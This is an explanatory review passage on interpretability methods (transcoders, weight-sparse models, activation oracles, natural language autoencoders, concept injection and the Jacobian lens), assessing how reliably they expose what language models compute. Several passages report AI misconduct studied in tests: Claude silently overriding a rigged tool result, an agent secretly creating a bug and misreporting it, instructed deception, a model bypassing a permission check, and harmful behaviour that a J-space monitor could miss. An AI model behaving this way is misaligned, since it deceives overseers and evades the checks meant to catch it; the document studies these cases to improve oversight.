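Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that a network performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a hand-built network that computes "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true". The network checks the two pairs in its first layer and combines the results in its second. The transcoder reproduced the output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from inputs to final answers. Training favors this shortcut because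 letting an active feature write to later layers adds little to the training penalty, while activating another feature adds more.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Transcoders trained to predict one layer each did not show this imbalance. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen their method compress a path of seven Copenhagen features into the first layer, and they acknowledged that this could hide how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

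This bias removes intermediate steps from the graph, so it is less of a threat to the Dallas result, where the researchers found such a step and then confirmed its effect in Claude itself. It is a bigger problem when a graph shows no intermediate step. For example, Claude might have done some real calculation before stating a cosine, even though the graph contained no sign of it.

Researchers outside Anthropic can investigate these problems because the company released its tools for open models in May 2025. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the model's own neurons instead of using transcoders. In Anthropic's comparison, transcoders did better than neurons on every measure of the graphs, but neurons are part of the model,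 so they can't have learned a different mechanism from it.

### OpenAI's models with few connections

OpenAI's researchers trained models with so few connections that a person could follow them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

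The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the model outside the circuit was held at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. This circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections is sufficient for the task, because it still works when the rest of the model is held at average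 values. Gao and colleagues also found that their circuits were necessary, since removing them while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

Gao and colleagues put their explanation of the circuit for closing nested lists to a more demanding test by using it to predict new mistakes. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text, so two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. They predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both predictions were correct, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than its fit to the examples used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists.

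The sparse connections also make it easier to describe a circuit for a whole task instead of one prompt. In a transcoder, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, because their directions happen to overlap. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the big advantage of sparse weights is that they don't have such connections.

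Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent roughly a working day on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

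To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment on another task. The researchers suggest training sparse models this way on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything a frontier model does.

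Two follow-ups in 2026 had mixed results. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated OpenAI's main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' true computations. This could happen because the search rewards any small circuit that performs the task, including one that works differently once the rest of the model is frozen at its average values. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing components this way is an imperfect test.

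In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They removed a weight, had a language model describe the passages where its removal changed the predictions, and tested the description on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that reliably passed this test, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary model, Pythia-70m. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter did. A successful description shows only when a weight matters, so researchers would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

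## Can a model's activations be translated into plain language?

An attribution graph can take hours to read, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Language models are good at putting things into words, so researchers have started training them to describe activations in English. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe it without needing a question.

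Both tools save a lot of work. But a language model can write a convincing description of something it has misread, and researchers can't easily tell which part of the activation led to which sentence.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its input. A researcher can insert an activation and ask, for example, what language the original text was in. To train an oracle, developers need activations for which they already know the answer. One dataset takes them from conversations in which an earlier instruction provides the answer, for example by telling the assistant to bring up quantum mechanics. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe also includes yes-or-no classification tasks and practice at predicting the words just before or after an activation.

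Oracles are most impressive when they recover information that isn't in the text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained to play Taboo, where it must get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle read the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations, even though it had not been trained on activations from models with specially added knowledge.

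An oracle may be able to answer most questions by working out the surrounding text from the activation and then answering as any reader of that text could. Researchers call the first step text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on one common set of tasks, a model that saw only the text did at least as well as the methods that read activations. Success on those tasks therefore can't show that a tool has learned anything about the model beyond the text the model was reading. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that the released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when researchers pressed them.

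The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. This is partly why they prefer NLAs. An oracle might answer yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" because that sounds plausible, whereas an NLA has to mention Russian without being asked about it. NLAs also don't need training examples with known answers.

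### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short passages of text. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. For each activation, training works as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and record an activation, usually from about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Scale it to length one.
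2. Insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. A learned map converts its last activation into a guess at the original.
4. Measure the squared distance between the guess and the original. Update the reconstructor to reduce this error, and update the verbalizer to make descriptions with small errors more likely.

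The verbalizer's update uses reinforcement learning, with the reconstruction error as a negative reward. Researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

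Plain copies of the model don't train well, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Anthropic therefore began with a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read texts that broke off partway and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude had seen only the texts, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained.

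The warm start typically brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing style close to what it was after the warm start. The penalty matters because the reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, reconstruction improved while the text turned into gibberish.

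### Testing the descriptions on Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot. At the end of the first line, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which agreed with the earlier evidence that Claude plans its rhymes. The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

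steering vector = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

Adding a large enough multiple of this vector at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

As in the Texas experiment, the result is too specific to be random damage, so the edit evidently affected the rhyme. The evidence for a plan is weaker, because a vector made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. The researchers recognized this problem and avoided it in another experiment, where they edited a description of which answers earned a reward. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, instead of adding a vector, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method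 consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

Another case came from Anthropic's safety tests of Opus 4.6 before its release. A user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and they influenced Claude's answer more than the tool's result did.

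The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph is good evidence about where 491 came from, but it doesn't establish what the words about deception meant.

The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a hidden code, for example in the choice or order of words. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to a few sentences caused a larger reduction, as one would expect, because it removes information.

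### How many of the claims are true?

NLAs often produce false claims about a text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which the NLA falsely described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". To measure how common such errors are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model compare individual claims with the original text. About 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about named people, places or works and 24% of its claims about other details. Most false claims were still on the right subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

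These figures cover only claims about the text. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what the model was thinking, because there is no original to check those claims against.

Outside researchers have found worse results in smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model use only the NLA's description to answer questions about each text, such as its topic, sentiment and grammar. They separately counted the claims in the descriptions that the text contradicted or didn't support.

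| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description of a model's activations can evidently be useful even when most of its claims are unreliable. One text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave his real name. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but it included several invented names.

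Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative but also contained more unsupported claims and writing errors. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind will make the claims true.

Independent researchers tested how much the warm start matters in an experiment on Qwen2.5 7B. They had Claude add "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. The researchers then trained another NLA from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods.

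| | True summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"True summaries" here means Claude's ordinary guesses. The NLA that started from falsehoods almost caught up on reconstruction, scoring 0.68 against the ordinary NLA's 0.70, yet more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Even the ordinary NLA's claims became less accurate as its reconstructions improved. No one could have told from the reconstruction scores alone that one NLA had learned from false descriptions.

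### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose a model reads only two kinds of text. Texts about dogs produce the activation (1, 0), and texts about cats produce (0, 1). A verbalizer that writes "cats" for the dog activation and "dogs" for the cat activation is always wrong. But the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's descriptions, so it learns to turn "cats" into (1, 0) and "dogs" into (0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero and the variance explained is 1, as they would be if every description were true.

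Paraphrase tests wouldn't reveal this, because a French translation of "this text is about cats" also leads to (1, 0). These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but not one in which the plain meaning of the sentence is consistently false.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found false codes of this general kind in all five standard training runs on artificial texts, whose correct descriptions were known exactly. Swapping in a separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes, because the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it.

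A more ordinary explanation for many of the false details in real NLAs is that they hardly affect the score. When Dingeto changed individual claims in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5 NLA, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test missed most cases even for a topic that the activation was known to encode. Still, the general subject seems to matter much more than the specifics. The final words of the text also matter. In the Carthage researchers' experiments, Claude usually quoted them correctly even when it was supposed to be lying. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token explained 0.67 of the variance.

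Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally common activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two average to zero, as all four do, so the description doesn't lower the reconstructor's expected error. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the descriptions were similarly useful.

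An accurate reconstruction also may not show that a description is right about what an activation does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If mentioning those words is enough to identify the activation, the reconstruction would be just as good without the claim about softening bad news, and could be just as good with a false claim in its place.

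Suppressing the activation would test the claim, because the model should become blunter if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld accept that the rabbit experiment provides this kind of evidence, but the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score.

### Can the descriptions show how a model reached its answer?

Descriptions would be especially valuable when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning. Independent researchers gave about 900 school competition problems to the open models Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and asked for immediate answers. They read the NLA's description of the last activation before each answer.

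A few descriptions seemed to show steps in the model's calculation. When Gemma had to find the slope of a line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description mentioned the formula for a slope, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. Such cases were rare, and the descriptions often didn't reliably predict the model's answer. Across 763 problems that Gemma got wrong, only two descriptions indicated the mistake reasonably clearly.

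In one of those two, the problem was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma said 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number, which is 561. The researchers edited the description to state the right problem, steered Gemma with the difference, and got 6.

The control weakens this evidence. Across 65 promising problems, steering with edited descriptions corrected 11 answers, while steering with a vector from a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to make Gemma answer correctly, regardless of the edit's content. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the verbalizer had guessed the problem and the answer and then filled in plausible steps between them.

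The verbalizer is a language model that can do arithmetic, so it may add computation of its own. In another test, an NLA described Qwen2.5 7B's activations while Qwen multiplied numbers. When Qwen was about to write the first digit of 7 × 24 = 168, the description included 9 × 12 = 108, which starts with the same digit. The digits matched 90.5% of the time, but a linear probe at the same layer identified the coming digit only 50.8% of the time. This suggests that the verbalizer was completing some of the calculation, though the probe may have missed information that wasn't stored along a direction.

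Qwen's mistakes, however, provide some evidence that the verbalizer was reading at least part of the answer from the activation. When Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description matched that digit in 88 of 137 cases and the correct one in only one, so the verbalizer wasn't just solving the problem correctly by itself. It might have made the same mistakes independently, since it began as a copy of Qwen, but reading the activation is the simpler explanation.

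In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of whether these tools help explain behaviour. They collected surprising responses from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

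Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change Gemma's behaviour. With only the transcript, it scored 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.808 with an NLA, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the results were similar for a Qwen model and when other models made the predictions.

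The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one case, a user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

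### Using the descriptions to form hypotheses

Anthropic doesn't recommend taking the descriptions literally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions in a text, and check important findings with other methods. True claims about the text recurred more often than false ones, which is some evidence for giving recurring claims more weight. It's less clear that this works for claims about a model's reasoning, because a verbalizer with a consistent bias would repeat the same mistake.

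Their best example of this approach comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the language Claude eventually used well before Claude wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions had led to a hypothesis the researchers could check, even if many of the details were false.

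A researcher might have thought of this without an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues, who include some of the NLA's developers, gave Claude Opus descriptions of the behaviours in four of Anthropic's published NLA case studies, but not their causes. Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case, including the mistranslated training data. The NLA may still have drawn attention to the right guess sooner, but these cases don't show that it found explanations that couldn't have been found without it.

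Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are easiest to find for ordinary behaviour, where developers need NLAs least. If a description indicates that a model is hiding a goal, there may be no training data or other record to confirm it. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by testing NLAs on a model with a planted goal and on prompts that vary in how closely they resemble safety tests. It is still uncertain how far success in those tests carries over to goals that nobody planted.

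Anthropic can fairly reply that most of the independent criticism concerns smaller models. The experiment with false summaries used Qwen2.5 7B and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's setup for that model. The Opus 4.6 NLA explained less of the variance than the one in that experiment, 0.61 against 0.70, but its claims were much more accurate. In Lek and colleagues' results, the NLAs for the two largest models also made fewer unsupported claims than the one for Qwen2.5 7B, though the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 27-billion-parameter one. Anthropic has released NLAs only for open models, so outsiders can't repeat these tests on Claude. A larger model may well produce better descriptions, but readers still can't use its reconstruction score to determine which of them are true.

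Careful checking is harder because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens, so researchers have to choose which positions to examine and may miss those where a claim fails to recur.

The difference between a hypothesis and a finding matters most when a developer uses a description to explain a model's misconduct. Suppose a model bypasses a permission check and an NLA produces a description of the model considering this legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it not considered the bypass legitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the activations and seen what the model does.

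## Which representations can a model report and reason with?

A natural language autoencoder needs a second model to describe an activation. Researchers could also ask the original model what it is thinking about, but it may make up an answer, as Claude did when it said it had carried the 1. To check a model's report about itself, they need to know independently what its activations contained, which they can do by putting something there themselves.

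### Injected thoughts

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. To make a vector for capital letters, he recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then told Claude Opus 4.1 that "thoughts" might be injected into its activations, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether it detected one. Claude reported noticing an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. In the matching control, with nothing injected, it reported detecting none.

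Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Some of the other models Lindsey tested also succeeded, but less often.

Lindsey asked whether Claude noticed anything, not just what it was thinking about, because a vector can push a model to say a word. If researchers inject "love" and ask a model what is on its mind, it may begin with a natural "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the vector makes that word more likely. But a "love" vector has no obvious connection with the answer "yes, I notice something". Claude also reported a thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence that the model represents the fact that it is having an unusual thought. He did not locate that representation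 in the activations.

In another experiment, the researchers put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude said the word was an accident. When they also injected a "bread" vector earlier in the conversation, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. This effect peaked at an earlier layer than Claude's ability to detect injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably have different mechanisms.

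A model needs less self-knowledge to notice that something is wrong than to identify what it is. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald replicated concept injection in open models and found that the models could detect a disturbance but often made up the concept. They also investigated whether a model reports an injection because the vector makes the ordinary text of the prompt look unusual. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that some details, such as Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

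Extra training helps models detect injections much better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect them with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The models named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training. Ordinary models may have more of this ability than they show, but the training could also have created some of it.

### The Jacobian lens

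A success rate doesn't show which activations a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for activations that would make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later.

Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and position t. If a researcher adds a tiny change δ to it, the change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect at a position t′ is proportional to δ:

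change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) × δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many prompts and positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last steps, which rescale the vector (norm), turn it into a score for each token (W_U) and convert the scores into probabilities (softmax):

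lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

The average matters because an activation's effect in one context reflects both its content and how the model is using it there. Suppose that strengthening an activation raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in each of three contexts, and also raises the score of "eight" by 0.9, but only in the context that asks about legs. "Eight" would rank first in that context alone, but averaged over all three, its increase is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for "spider".

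An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the model's last steps directly to the activation. This assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final one, which works fairly well in late layers and badly in earlier ones. On one prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only meaningless fragments before that.

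Researchers could instead train a linear map to predict the final output from each layer, as the "tuned lens" does, but this tends to find the model's final answer and miss the intermediate steps. Nanda explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, that a trained map learns everything that usually follows from an activation, including what later layers will compute from it. The Jacobian, by contrast, measures only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger much of that later computation.

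Others have since worked on the theory behind the J-lens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that the J-lens vector for a word is the direction in which a small change raises that word's score fastest, averaged over contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows how the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear readout, and how non-linear computation makes the two differ.

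### What counts as the J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. There are more of these vectors than numbers in an activation, so almost any activation could be written as a sum of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of at most k J-lens vectors, where k is usually 25 or less.

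The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. The J-space part never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance in activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave meaningful readings from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly predicted the next token.

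### Changing what the model has in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens's list, and Claude said "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer and rugby J-lens vectors, Claude said "Rugby".

A swap exchanges the amounts of two vectors in an activation and leaves everything else alone. In the two-number example from the beginning, the activation (3, 1) contained 1.25 times the Texas direction and 2.25 times the cattle direction. Swapping them gives

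2.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.25 × (1, 0) = (2.6, 1.8)

The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that the swap changed what Claude said. A different direction that also represented rugby might have worked just as well. To test this, the researchers derived concept vectors without the lens, by taking activations from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps with each.

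A similar test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must identify the spider before answering "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". The table shows how often each kind of swap worked.

| What the researchers swapped | Chosen item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
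|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately derived vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. But the researchers rescaled the parts in the first test, so the 59% and 5% compare the effects of equal-sized changes, not how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

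The "spider" vector might also have contained some of the answer "8". If so, swapping the animals would have bypassed the second step and should have taken effect at the same depth as swapping the answers. The animal swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which supports a real intermediate step, like the one researchers found between Dallas and Austin.

Claude can also use one J-space representation to answer several kinds of question. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. *J-Space* (2026), an outside explanation of the paper, reasonably concludes that the model reuses the concept but that the concept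 doesn't fully control the answer.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "orange", along with words such as "imagine" and "thinking". When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens listed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Nothing about fruit or arithmetic appeared in the copied text.

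Claude's control was imperfect. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have a similar problem when told not to think of a white bear.

The researchers also repeated the injected-thought experiment with J-lens vectors. Claude named the injected concept in most trials, far more often than in Lindsey's original tests. But they had written the start of Claude's answer, which claimed that it had detected a thought. Without an injection, the most likely continuation was "elephant". These trials show that a J-space vector can determine which concept Claude names, but they don't show that Claude noticed the injection.

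### What works without the J-space

Claude can use information that it doesn't bring into the J-space. When it continues a passage with lines of a certain width, it must track the number of characters to place each line break. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". The same swap then changed its answer to "65".

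The lens can also show information that the model isn't using from the J-space for its current task. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in its J-space whatever the task. After researchers replaced it with "French", Claude said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

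To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, since removing those would obviously have changed its output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Claude still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarization and writing sonnets.

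Claude's performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately, perhaps because written steps can replace some of what the J-space would otherwise hold. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space. Software that monitors only the J-space could therefore miss it.

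### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things when someone asks it to reflect should also change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5, with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Run the model on tasks from its ordinary training and stop it at a random point.
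2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Give the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, and have it write a reflection on the situation.
4. Remove the principles, and train the model to produce the reflection without them. Don't train it on the rest of the task.

The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. One test used transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. When asked for a progress report, the model scored 0.25 for dishonesty before training and 0.07 after. In role-plays where its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

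After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the dishonesty score on the bug reports rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the new J-space contents caused most of the improvement on that test. The evidence from the role-plays is less clear, because removing the vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10.

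Nanda liked the method but thought it provided little evidence for the theory behind it, because several other accounts of language models could have motivated the same training. For example, reading and writing about honesty might make a model more honest wherever the text appears. Researchers could test this by training another model on the same reflections without the tasks that prompted them.

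### Is the J-space a global workspace?

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain why people are conscious of only some of the information in their brains. It holds that many specialized processes run in parallel without consciousness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all those processes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude, because the model can report its contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them for many tasks, while routine processing mostly goes on without it.

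In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They distinguish global availability, where information is available for flexible use, from self-monitoring, where a system represents its own knowledge and errors. They think Claude meets the condition of global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring.

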